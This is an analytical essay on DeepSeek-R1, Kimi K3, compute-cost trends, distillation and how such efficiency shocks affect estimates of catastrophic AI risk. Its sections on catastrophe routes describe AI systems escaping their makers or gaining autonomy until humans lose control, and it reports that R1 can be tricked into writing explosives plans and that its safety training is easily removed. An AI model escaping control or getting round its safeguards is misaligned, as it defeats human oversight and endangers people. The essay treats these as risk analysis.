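# Efficiency shocks such as DeepSeek-R1 and estimates of catastrophic AI risk

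## DeepSeek-R1 and the question it raised about AI risk

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model released on 20 January 2025 by DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company affiliated with a Chinese hedge fund. It is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. R1 scored about as well on mathematics and science tests as o1, the reasoning model of the American company OpenAI, and DeepSeek charged about one twenty-seventh of o1's price. DeepSeek also let anyone download the model.

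Most public discussion of R1 was about share prices and the rivalry between the United States and China, but some was about catastrophic risk. Some researchers and executives think advanced AI could cause human extinction, and several of the safeguards they favour work best if only a few rich companies can build the most capable systems. R1 raised doubts about whether that condition would hold. It is less clear how much R1 should change estimates of the risk.

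### How DeepSeek built R1

R1 is built on an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek (2024) announced on 26 December. A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts to improve the model's predictions. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), its "mixture of experts" design uses only 37 billion of them to process each token (a word or part of a word). DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens.

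From these numbers one can work out the model's training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training it. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per active parameter for each token:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Algorithmic efficiency is the performance a given amount of training compute produces, and it rises as methods improve. V3's mixture-of-experts design raises it by letting the model store what it has learned in 671 billion parameters while using only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek also saved money without reducing the number of operations. Its engineers did much of the arithmetic with short, 8-bit numbers and arranged the work so that the chips kept computing while they exchanged data, so the chips performed more operations per hour. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier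 research and trial runs.

V3 learned mainly by imitating text. To turn it into a reasoner, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a rule scores the attempts, and an update makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. For the experimental one, R1-Zero, DeepSeek gave the base model problems with checkable answers, such as competition mathematics and programming. The model wrote its reasoning and then an answer, and a program checked the answer. The reward depended on whether the answer was right and in the required format, not on the quality of the reasoning.

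The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples several answers to the same question and compares the reward rᵢ of each with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. If every attempt at a question fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore needs a base model that already solves some hard problems some of the time. This requirement is easy to overlook when discussing how cheap the reasoning step was.

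Starting from this base model, R1-Zero went from solving 15.6% of problems on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, to solving 77.9% by the end of training. Its answers also grew longer during training, although the researchers had not told it to reason for longer. But its prose was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, the team began with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, ran reinforcement learning, trained the model again on a mixture of reasoning and ordinary writing, and finished with a round of training aimed at making it helpful and harmless. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, only slightly more than R1-Zero, but 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of user preference, where R1-Zero had scored 24.7. Nearly all of the improvement in mathematics therefore came from reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, while coding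 gained more from the later stages.

DeepSeek also published six smaller models that it made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It used about 800,000 samples produced with R1's help to train existing Qwen models from Alibaba and Llama models from Meta. DeepSeek (2025) reports that the two largest performed about as well as o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model.

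How much a distilled model inherits from its teacher is disputed. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Marco Taboga (2026), an economist at the Bank of Italy, points out that the model learns from situations the teacher reached but gets no practice in the situations its own mistakes lead to. If it strays from the teacher's path with probability ε at each step, the chance that it strays at least once in T steps is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ. If ε is 1%, that chance is about 10% over ten steps and 63% over a hundred. A distilled model may therefore come close to its teacher on short tests but fall well behind on long tasks. Taboga regards the matter as unsettled.

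V3, R1 and the distilled models are all open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, though the training data and full development process may still be secret. With a closed model, users send their requests to the developer's servers, where the developer can refuse them, watch for abuse or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights permanently loses these controls. People can then use and modify the model "without any authoritative oversight", as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts it. Guo and colleagues concede that further training could undo R1's safety protections. They also concede that users can trick the model into writing dangerous material, such as plans for making explosives, and that its better reasoning makes such plans more workable.

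### The fall in Nvidia's shares, and Kimi K3

Share prices took several days to react. On Monday 27 January, shares in Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, closed 17.0% below Friday's close. Investors had reasoned that if a model this good cost so little to train and run, AI companies would need fewer chips. But Taboga reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the spring of 2025 to $82 billion a year later, because cheaper AI led people to use much more of it.

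The fall is better evidence of what people had expected, which matters because an efficiency shock is a release that shows near-frontier performance at a cost far below what most observers expected. (A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date.) R1 was plainly a shock to the stock market. It was less of a shock to people who had been tracking costs, including Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, who held that it was roughly on the existing trend. R1 came after o1 and about matched it, so it did not extend the frontier. It is an example of catch-up progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a level of performance that someone has already reached. Frontier progress, by contrast, consists of efficiency gains that raise the best performance attainable at the largest scale.

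Eighteen months later, a second Chinese release drew the same comparisons. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), so few people could run it on their own machines. At release it scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge, and ranked third behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, analysts had not expected a Chinese model as strong as Fable until early 2027.

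K3's timing was surprising this time, but its price hardly was. By Taboga's figures, running the whole Artificial Analysis test suite cost $2,437 with K3, 29% less than the $3,443 it cost with GPT-5.6 Sol, while another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, cost $712. These figures do not support some early coverage that said K3 matched American models at a fraction of their cost. Moonshot made no claim about cheap training comparable to DeepSeek's. Nvidia's shares fell 4.6% between 15 and 17 July, in a week with plenty of other bad news for chip shares. Rival Chinese laboratories lost the most, with Zhipu AI down 35.1% and MiniMax down 17.1%.

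R1 combined open weights near the frontier with a dramatic fall in cost. K3 is useful for thinking about risk because it has open weights near the frontier without that fall in cost. An argument that needs only open weights near the frontier applies to K3 at least as well as to R1, but K3 gives little support to an argument based on cheap training. Taboga still chose to compare these two releases on 23 October 2026, which suggests, but does not prove, that no later release had moved markets on the same scale.

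### Two routes to catastrophe

A catastrophe estimate is a stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster by a given date. There are no past cases from which to calculate this probability, so people estimate it by judgement, usually by imagining how the disaster would happen and asking how likely each step is.

Two routes dominate these scenarios. One is deliberate misuse, where people direct an AI system towards mass harm, for instance by having it help them make a biological weapon. The other is loss of control, where AI systems act on aims that nobody intended and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. This could happen abruptly, with a single system that escapes its makers, or by degrees, as companies and governments under competitive pressure hand over more and more decisions. If M stands for a catastrophe through misuse and L for one through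 loss of control, then

P(catastrophe) = P(M) + P(L) − P(M and L)

A cheap copy affects the two probabilities differently. The chance of M depends on how many people have access to a dangerous system, how many of them would use it to do harm, and how good the defences are. A copy gives more people access, which matters once the original is dangerous enough. The chance of L depends more on the most capable systems and how careful their builders are. A cheaper version of an existing system changes neither much, unless it changes how the leading developers behave or gives more careless people control of powerful systems.

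### First readings of the risk

In *Import AI 397*, an issue of his newsletter dated 27 January 2025, the day Nvidia's stock fell, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark concluded that AI proliferation was now guaranteed. The 800,000 samples impressed him most. He reasoned that if so few samples could turn an ordinary model into a reasoner, controlling chips and electricity would no longer be enough. It would also be necessary to stop strong models' reasoning traces from leaking through the websites that serve them. OpenAI had hidden o1's traces, which made copying harder. Clark described the change as a "one-way ratchet" and thought such precautions were pointless now that R1 was free to download.

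Clark's argument holds for the reasoning step but is weaker for the steps before it. He wrote of converting any "sufficiently powerful base model", which somebody still has to pay for or give away. Several companies were giving theirs away in January 2025, so that condition was met, but it could fail later if developers stopped publishing strong base models. Taboga's doubts about imitation over long tasks also apply to distilled copies, though less to people who run the reinforcement learning themselves, as DeepSeek had shown them how to do.

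Zvi Mowshowitz took the same point further in *On DeepSeek's r1*, a blog post written within days of the release. He guessed that getting from V3 to R1 had cost $2 million to $3 million in compute. At that price, he argued, publishing a base model in effect publishes the reasoning version too. DeepSeek later put the compute for the reinforcement-learning stage at about $294,000, so if anything he had understated his case. He added that removing a published model's safety training is trivial and that nobody can recall the weights. The only dependable protection, then, is that the models are not yet capable enough to do the worst things. He doubted the usual reply, that well-meaning people with better AI can hold off the rest, because they would have to keep their lead indefinitely and be willing to use it.

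Mowshowitz thinks the danger goes beyond misuse. He expects that once capable systems are freely available, competition will push everyone to give them more autonomy, until humans have lost any real say without anyone having wanted that. This is an argument that open release contributes to gradual loss of control, and he acknowledged that it depends on systems far more capable than R1. He was fairly calm about R1 itself. He thought it meaningfully raised the risk of catastrophe, but guessed that society would probably muddle through. In one passage he called it "not obvious" whether the model made human survival more or less likely on balance, and in another he wrote that continuing on this path made extinction more likely. The two statements are consistent if the first is about one release and the second is about a policy of releasing ever stronger models.

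He also held that the fundamental facts had already been "priced in". This matters for estimates of catastrophic risk because evidence should change a probability only to the extent that it was unexpected. A reader who already assumed in 2024 that rivals would copy o1 within months and publish the result had little reason to revise their estimate in January 2025.

In the *Spectator* article *DeepSeek shows the stakes for humanity couldn't be higher*, Connor Leahy, who led the AI company Conjecture, emphasized the danger from weak and hostile states. He saw R1 as a collection of engineering tricks that other teams could easily repeat. He expected that, without restrictions, American innovations would reach other countries within months, and that states such as North Korea would "piggyback" on American and Chinese work to step up their attacks. But he considered loss of control the greater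 danger, because he thought whoever first builds an AI as capable as a human at most tasks will soon lose control of it. He called for a worldwide ban on developing such systems.

If the first project to succeed is bound to end in disaster, the number of others close behind makes little difference. The spread of the technology increases the risk of losing control only if some developers would manage it safely and others would not, because each new developer is then another chance of failure. Leahy's case for worrying about copies is therefore stronger on misuse than on loss of control. It is also strong on the practical difficulty of a ban, since an agreement has to bind and inspect more groups as more become able to build a dangerous system.

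### The question with timelines set aside

Part of the alarm in January 2025 was that dangerous systems might arrive sooner. Earlier arrival would leave less time to prepare. It would also raise the estimated probability of catastrophe by any fixed date, because more of the dangerous period would fall before that date. But even if R1 didn't change when the most advanced systems arrive, it might still matter for three other reasons.

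One is the spread of capable models to more companies, states and individuals. Another is oversight. Governments have tied some legal duties to compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which the duties apply to a model or its developer. These thresholds cover fewer capable models if developers can reach the same performance with fewer operations. The last is what R1 revealed about how AI improves. Mowshowitz saw in its training the beginnings of a loop in which better models produce better reasoning to train on, with no natural place for humans. If such loops grow strong enough, they lead to software-driven acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up because AI systems improve AI methods, without matching growth in chips. R1's own loop was modest and relied on people to supply the problems and the means of checking the answers.

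If the arrival date of advanced AI stays the same, does wider spread make catastrophe more likely, and does weaker oversight? Is an episode like R1 good evidence that software-driven acceleration is coming, and if so, how much should that raise estimates of catastrophic risk?

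## How much of the cost reduction was new

R1 is a reason to revise an estimate only to the extent that it was a surprise, and the size of the surprise depends on how much further costs fell than they would have fallen anyway:

surprise = observed fall in cost ÷ fall expected from the trend

The new part of V3's cost reduction can be estimated by dividing the whole reduction by the one the existing trend would have produced. If V3 cost a sixth as much as a comparable American model, and the trend alone would have produced the same saving, the ratio is 1 and the reduction was no surprise. A ratio of 10 would suggest that something new had happened. Both numbers are hard to establish, because American companies rarely publish what a model cost and estimates of the trend range from about 3× to about 60× a year.

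### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek's figure is an estimate of rent. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the company counted the hours its chips had worked and multiplied them by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

2.788 million GPU-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

The chips were H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market. Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, took 2.664 million of the hours, or 96%. Teaching the model to handle long documents took another 119,000, and post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, took 5,000. DeepSeek trained the model on its own cluster of 2,048 chips, so nobody paid a bill for $5.576 million.

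The GPU-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 are believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied general scaling formulas to a model of V3's size and arrived at about 2.5 million GPU-hours, some 10% below DeepSeek's figure. V3 therefore fits the known relationship between a model's size, its data and its compute. A cruder check, spreading 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations over the pretraining hours, gives about 340 trillion operations a second per chip, well within an H800's capacity. But this check relies on DeepSeek's count of training tokens. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei accepted the $5.6 million for the sake of argument while noting that outsiders can verify V3's size but not how many tokens it was trained on.

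The larger problem is that the figure omits the cost of the earlier research, the trial runs and the engineers' pay. During post-training, DeepSeek trained V3 to reason partly by distilling a model from the R1 series, and the figure also omits the cost of making that model.

The headline figure also excludes the full price of the hardware. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, a mixture of H100s, H800s and the less powerful H20s. Amodei warned that the report might be wrong, but estimated that this many chips would cost about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, the 2,048 chips that trained V3 would have cost about $41 million to buy, seven times the headline figure, although the training run used them for less than two months. Amodei also guessed that the major American AI companies had only two or three times as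 many chips as DeepSeek. If so, DeepSeek was a well-equipped laboratory whose final training run was cheap.

DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in 2025 that R1's reinforcement-learning stage cost $294,000, enough for 147,000 GPU-hours at $2 an hour. Adding V3's training cost brings the total to $5.87 million, close to the "roughly $6 million" that Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* gives as R1's reported training cost.

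Another model had a similarly low training cost, so the $294,000 is less implausible than it may look. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists the cost of M1, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. M1's reinforcement-learning stage used 512 H800s for three weeks and cost about $530,000.

These stages were cheap mainly because the method was new. Amodei explained that every developer was still spending little on this kind of training, and that going from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He expected spending to rise quickly into the hundreds of millions of dollars, after which few companies could keep up. Kimi K3's third place in July 2026 is evidence against that last prediction, though Moonshot has not shown that it kept up cheaply.

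The $5.6 million is a fair starting point for the cost of repeating V3, because a company that follows a published method pays for something like the final run, plus its own mistakes. A company that has to find the method also pays for the experiments that failed, so the figure is a poor guide to the cost of inventing V3.

### Amodei's estimate of the trend

In his essay, published within days of the fall in Nvidia's shares, Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about 4× a year. His team had put the rate at 1.68× in 2020, but he thought progress had sped up since, and that figure left out better hardware and more efficient use of it. He compared V3 with American models developed about a year earlier, chiefly Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o. On the trend alone, an equally good model should have cost a quarter to a third as much to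 train by January 2025.

V3 was not equally good, in his view. He placed it about 2× behind on the scaling curve, meaning that the American developers could have matched it with half the compute they had actually used. The two factors multiply:

expected fall = gᵗ × q

Here g is the annual rate, t is the time in years between the two models, and q is the saving from accepting a weaker model. With g = 4, t = 1 and q = 2, the expected fall is 8×. Amodei concluded that a model like V3 at an eighth of the American cost would have been "totally normal".

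The test also requires the American cost, which he gave only roughly, saying that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $20 million to $50 million, V3 was 3.6 to 9 times cheaper. Dividing by 8 gives a surprise of 0.5 to 1.1, which supports his remark that DeepSeek was on the trend at best.

His choice of a full year makes the argument look a little stronger than it is. Elsewhere in the essay he described V3 as close to American models that were seven to ten months older. Over that interval, a rate of 4× a year with the same allowance for quality implies a fall in cost of only 4.5× to 6.3×. The actual fall was then between 0.6 and 2 times the expected one, so V3 might have cost half as much as the trend implied, but not a tenth as much.

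Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek, and he wrote the essay to defend American export controls on chips. The conclusion that DeepSeek had done nothing unusual would also have reassured Anthropic's investors. He supplied the 4× rate, the 2× quality gap and the cost of Sonnet, and outsiders could not check any of them directly. His argument therefore needs testing against other models and other people's measurements.

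The most awkward comparison for him is with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Meta trained it for 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, which are better chips than DeepSeek's, and V3 performed at least as well after 2.788 million. That is an elevenfold reduction in the five months between the two releases. At 4× a year, five months should bring a 1.8× reduction, so the actual reduction was about six times larger than expected.

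But Llama was unusually expensive for a model of its ability. It uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every token, whereas V3 uses 37 billion, and some researchers think Meta made up for inefficient methods by using more compute. The elevenfold gap therefore reflects how far Meta was behind the best American laboratories as well as any improvements DeepSeek made. Llama was also one of the few large American models with a published training cost, so people outside the industry had little else to compare V3 with. That may be why V3 surprised them so much more than it surprised Amodei.

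The gap between R1's price and o1's is an even worse guide, because a price includes whatever profit the seller can get, and OpenAI had little competition in reasoning models for a few months.

Amodei found R1 less interesting than V3 because it essentially replicated o1. In the comments on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a copy of his essay on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that the team behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests thought R1-Zero significantly more important than R1, and asked whether the big laboratories had already known what it showed. They may have, but most other people did not know that R1-Zero's method would work until DeepSeek published it, so the release added to public knowledge even if the price was ordinary.

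### Other measurements of the trend

The best-known measurement before R1 came from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which used data on language models from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance fell about 3× a year, halving roughly every eight months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this estimate alongside Amodei's guess and a third figure, also about 3× a year, which other researchers derived from the prices of open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Anyone following the subject in January 2025 could reasonably have expected 3× or 4× a year.

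Two estimates from December 2025 are higher. The first is by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study that Google DeepMind paid for. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, C. Within a family of models that share the same methods and data, C rises with the logarithm of training compute F:

C = k log F + b

The slope k is how much capability increases with extra compute. The intercept b represents the quality of the methods and rises as they improve. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). With Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, that factor is about 6 per year.

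The 6× estimate is very uncertain because k appears in the exponent and the researchers had only three model families from which to estimate it, all versions of Llama. The first two families gave rates of about 5× and 4×. The third, Llama 3.1, gave 20×, because extra compute seemed to help those models less, which left better methods to account for more of the improvement. With statistical error included, the plausible range runs from 1×, meaning no progress, to 50×. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best methods at each date, rather than the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9×.

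The second estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. The researcher took a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and, for each score, recorded the least compute that had been enough to reach it by each date. (The index has changed since, so these scores are not comparable with K3's 57.) The slope of the line through those points is the rate of catch-up at that score. The median slope was 16× a year and a weighted average was about 60×.

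Whether V3's cost was lower than expected depends on the assumed rate of cost decline. This table gives the expected fall in cost for a model 2× behind on the scaling curve, for three possible time gaps. The observed fall relative to Sonnet was between 3.6× and 9×.

| Annual rate | Source | 7 months | 10 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3.8× | 5.0× | 6× |
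| 4× | Amodei | 4.5× | 6.3× | 8× |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 5.7× | 8.9× | 12× |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 10× | 20× | 32× |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 22× | 61× | 120× |

If methods were improving 3× a year, the surprise could be as large as 2.4× with the shortest gap, equivalent to about ten months of progress arriving early. At 6× a year, V3 was roughly on the trend or somewhat behind it, and at MIRI's rates it was clearly behind. The surprise would reach 4.5× only if methods had not been improving at all, which is the very bottom of the range in the Rosetta Stone paper.

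### Why the rates differ

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The 3× figure covers pretraining up to 2023, before developers began training models to reason. MIRI's rates cover 2023 to 2025 and include everything that raises a score, including reinforcement learning and distillation, while Ho and colleagues left out distilled models. MIRI also set out to measure only catch-up progress. Followers can train on a leader's outputs and already know that the goal is attainable, so their costs can fall faster than the frontier advances.

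The higher rates may also overstate what users gain. Commenters on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* pointed out that later developers are more likely to tune their models to popular tests, and that test questions leak into training data over time. Reasoning models also complicate the measurement because they use less compute in training but more each time someone uses them.

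MIRI's weighted average depends heavily on one outlier. The slopes for individual scores ranged from 2× to nearly 30,000× a year. The highest slope is for a score of 45, which has less than seven months of data, and it contributes about 30% of the weighted total. Without it, the average drops from about 60× to 25×. The median of 16× is the better summary because outliers hardly affect it. The researcher's forecast for the following year was more cautious than the title, at 20× with an 80% chance of falling between 2× and 200×.

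The sharpest critic in the comments also agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up. He predicted that the compute needed for a score of 65 would fall nearly 13×, from 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in September 2025 to around 3 × 10²³ a year later. A rate of 10× to 20× a year therefore seems reasonable for followers, though there is little evidence.

Nobody had that rate in January 2025, so it would be a mistake to use it to declare R1 a disappointment. Some of the data behind it could not have existed then. For two of the scores, MIRI's series starts on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1 and its distilled versions, so the slope at those scores reflects how quickly later models undercut that day's releases. The estimate of how fast followers catch up in general changed during 2025. That is a good reason to revise expectations about the spread of AI, but the estimate comes from dozens of models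 and would stand without R1.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these rates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by removing modern improvements from small models one at a time and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. Most improvements saved less than 2×. The tested improvements together saved 7.9×, and adding other researchers' estimates for better data and other innovations kept the total below 100×. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated a total gain of 22,000× between 2012 and 2023.

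Their explanation is that a few improvements grow more valuable as models get bigger. The most important was the change from the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one step at a time, to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Suppose that the old method's error falls with compute C as C⁻ᵃ, and the new method's error falls as C⁻ᵇ, with b larger than a. The factor by which the new method reduces the compute needed for the same error is then

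f(C) = constant × C^(1 − a/b)

The saving is the same at every scale if a and b are equal, and grows with C if b is larger. In the experiments, a transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 2023 budgets and estimated a 352-fold saving. In 2022, developers corrected how they divide compute between larger models and more data, which multiplied the saving by another 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could account for.

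The extrapolation is long, from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters to budgets of around 10²² FLOP. The earlier paper also looked for gains that grow with scale and judged them negligible, but it relied on curves fitted to historical results rather than on experiments. The later approach seems more convincing because it compares the methods directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress so far has favoured large scales, and considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only developers with enough compute to exploit them. That case matters for any forecast that AI research will speed itself up without more chips.

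The apparent pace of efficiency progress depends on the baseline model. Gundlach and colleagues imagined a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The models' efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary transformer, because the mixture-of-experts design gives a constant saving of about 2×. A long historical trend is therefore weaker evidence of the next year's gains than it appears.

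This means that a saving DeepSeek achieved on V3 with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP may not be available to someone with a thousandth of that compute. It also suggests that the design for which V3 became famous explains only a modest part of its low cost. Much of the rest may come from the training data. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, where several contributors to the Rosetta Stone paper work, suggests that better data rather than better algorithms might account for most of the recent gains.

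### Distillation

The output of a stronger model is a good source of training data. Using it this way is called distillation, and American officials believe that Chinese companies have relied heavily on the method. In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that distillation allowed foreign developers to release models that appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

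On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA made the accusation in more detail in a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) reports that the agencies listed which American systems each company had distilled and for what purpose, such as solving mathematics problems or reviewing code. In a passage that CyberScoop quotes, the agencies described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. They also called the $5.6 million figure misleading.

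China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations baseless the next day. According to the translation in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique, accused Washington of a double standard, and said that American developers had themselves disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance".

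The agencies are right about the $5.6 million figure if people take it for the cost of developing V3 from scratch, but DeepSeek had said in its own paper what the figure excludes. Whether copying made the training run itself cheap is a separate question. The answer depends on where the copied material would have entered the process, so counting queries cannot settle it.

Distillation from OpenAI's models can hardly have replaced much pretraining, which took 96% of V3's chip time. In written testimony to the House select committee on China, Yusuf Mahmood judged that DeepSeek's first distillation efforts probably produced a few thousand samples. Five thousand samples of 10,000 tokens each would come to 50 million tokens, or about 0.0003% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. Mahmood also notes that V3 often identifies itself as ChatGPT. This is some evidence that DeepSeek queried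 OpenAI's systems, but V3 could also have learned the name from ChatGPT's writing, which has been common on the web since 2023.

A few thousand samples could still have made a difference in post-training, since R1's own training began with about that many examples. But R1-Zero did almost as well in mathematics without those starting examples, so imitation at that stage cannot explain most of R1's mathematical ability. Copying may have helped most in ways that don't appear in the accounts, such as showing the engineers what a good answer looked like or saving them experiments.

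The case is stronger for later models. Mahmood cites Anthropic's report of more than 16 million exchanges in recent campaigns against it, of which Anthropic attributed over 13 million to MiniMax. That is thousands of times more than the early efforts he attributes to DeepSeek, though these numbers come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses.

Some analysts nevertheless think distillation explains little of Kimi K3. The model's size gives them some support, because Moonshot still had to pretrain 2.8 trillion parameters, and answers from Claude or GPT can't replace that pretraining. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told an audience in Dallas that because the Chinese rely on distillation, they "can never get ahead of us". That would follow if they only distilled, but a company can distil a model to get started and then improve its own by reinforcement learning,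 in which case the teacher's ability no longer limits it.

Copying is also less separate from the trend than the political argument implies, because MIRI's catch-up rates already include the benefit of distillation. Proof that DeepSeek had copied would therefore lower one's opinion of its engineers, but it would not change how fast followers have been catching up. It would change the forecast only if American companies could stop the copying.

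The evidence on V3 favours the ordinary trend of falling costs, with perhaps a factor of two left over for DeepSeek's engineering and any help from other models. R1 added a method that was new to the public and cheap to apply. Without a training cost for Kimi K3, a release with a known amount of compute would be a better test of the three explanations, because they lead to different expectations about it.

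| Explanation | What the next cheap model should look like | What would count against the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A new idea | Its cost is far below the trend. Other developers, including the leaders, get the same saving soon after they learn the method, and then costs fall at the usual rate again. | The model's compute fits the standard scaling formulas and its savings come from many small improvements. |
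| The ordinary trend | It needs about a third to a quarter of the compute that a similar model needed a year earlier, or perhaps a tenth or less if it is catching up with a leader. It could come from any competent developer with enough chips. | Costs fall suddenly by much more than this, or stop falling when developers stop adding compute. |
| Copying | It appears only after developers can query a stronger model. It comes close to that model on short tests, does worse on long tasks, and takes longer to arrive if the leaders restrict access. | It surpasses every model its developer could have queried, or arrives just as quickly after access has closed. |

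## Who gains when training becomes cheaper, and how long leads last

Cheaper training lets small developers build models that only large ones could afford before, which may help them catch up. Large developers can also use the same methods, with bigger budgets. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes both effects with a simple model. This model also helps separate the effect of lower costs on a leader's advantage from the effect of copying and publication.

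### The access effect and the performance effect

The model relates the money a developer spends on training compute to the performance of the resulting AI:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money, f_h turns money into operations, and f_a turns operations into performance. Cheaper or faster chips improve f_h, and better methods improve f_a. Performance, p, is a directly measurable quantity, such as how well a language model predicts text it has not seen. It can rise smoothly while a practical capability, such as solving programming problems, appears quite suddenly.

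Pilz and colleagues combine the two conversions into one function, p = f_c(i), where p is performance and i is the money invested. Performance rises each year for any given i, so every actor, including the leader, reaches a higher level on the same budget. This is the performance effect. The money needed to reach a fixed level of performance also falls, so more actors can reach it. This is the access effect, and it can be large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly 4× a year from better chips and better methods together.

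Pilz and colleagues make no claim about the exact shape of f_c. A convenient assumption is that performance rises with the logarithm of spending, and that a dollar of training becomes g times as effective each year:

p = a + k ln(gᵗ × i)

The gap between a leader and a follower is then

p_leader − p_follower = k ln(i_leader / i_follower)

The efficiency term gᵗ cancels out, so an improvement that the leader and follower can both use raises both by the same amount and leaves the gap unchanged. Cheaper training therefore narrows a lead only if it helps the follower more than the leader. By the time a small company or an individual can afford a capability, the biggest spenders have usually moved on to another. Pilz and colleagues expect the same with dangerous capabilities, which large developers would usually find first and others would reach later.

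Followers catch up when performance nears a ceiling, because the performance effect fades while the access effect continues. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra spending barely improved them after that. A ceiling can also be practical. A voice control that only has to recognize a fixed list of commands gains nothing from recognizing rare words better. A leader could therefore be far ahead in general but hardly better at one particular dangerous task, if weaker models already do that task well enough. In zero-sum contests such as financial trading, however, a tiny advantage can be worth a great deal.

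Developers also have unequal access to methods. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. A secret method improves f_a for its owner alone and widens the gap. R1 was unusual because a follower published its method, so the leaders could use it too, with more compute. Leaders have also increased their spending faster than others. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and that GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023.

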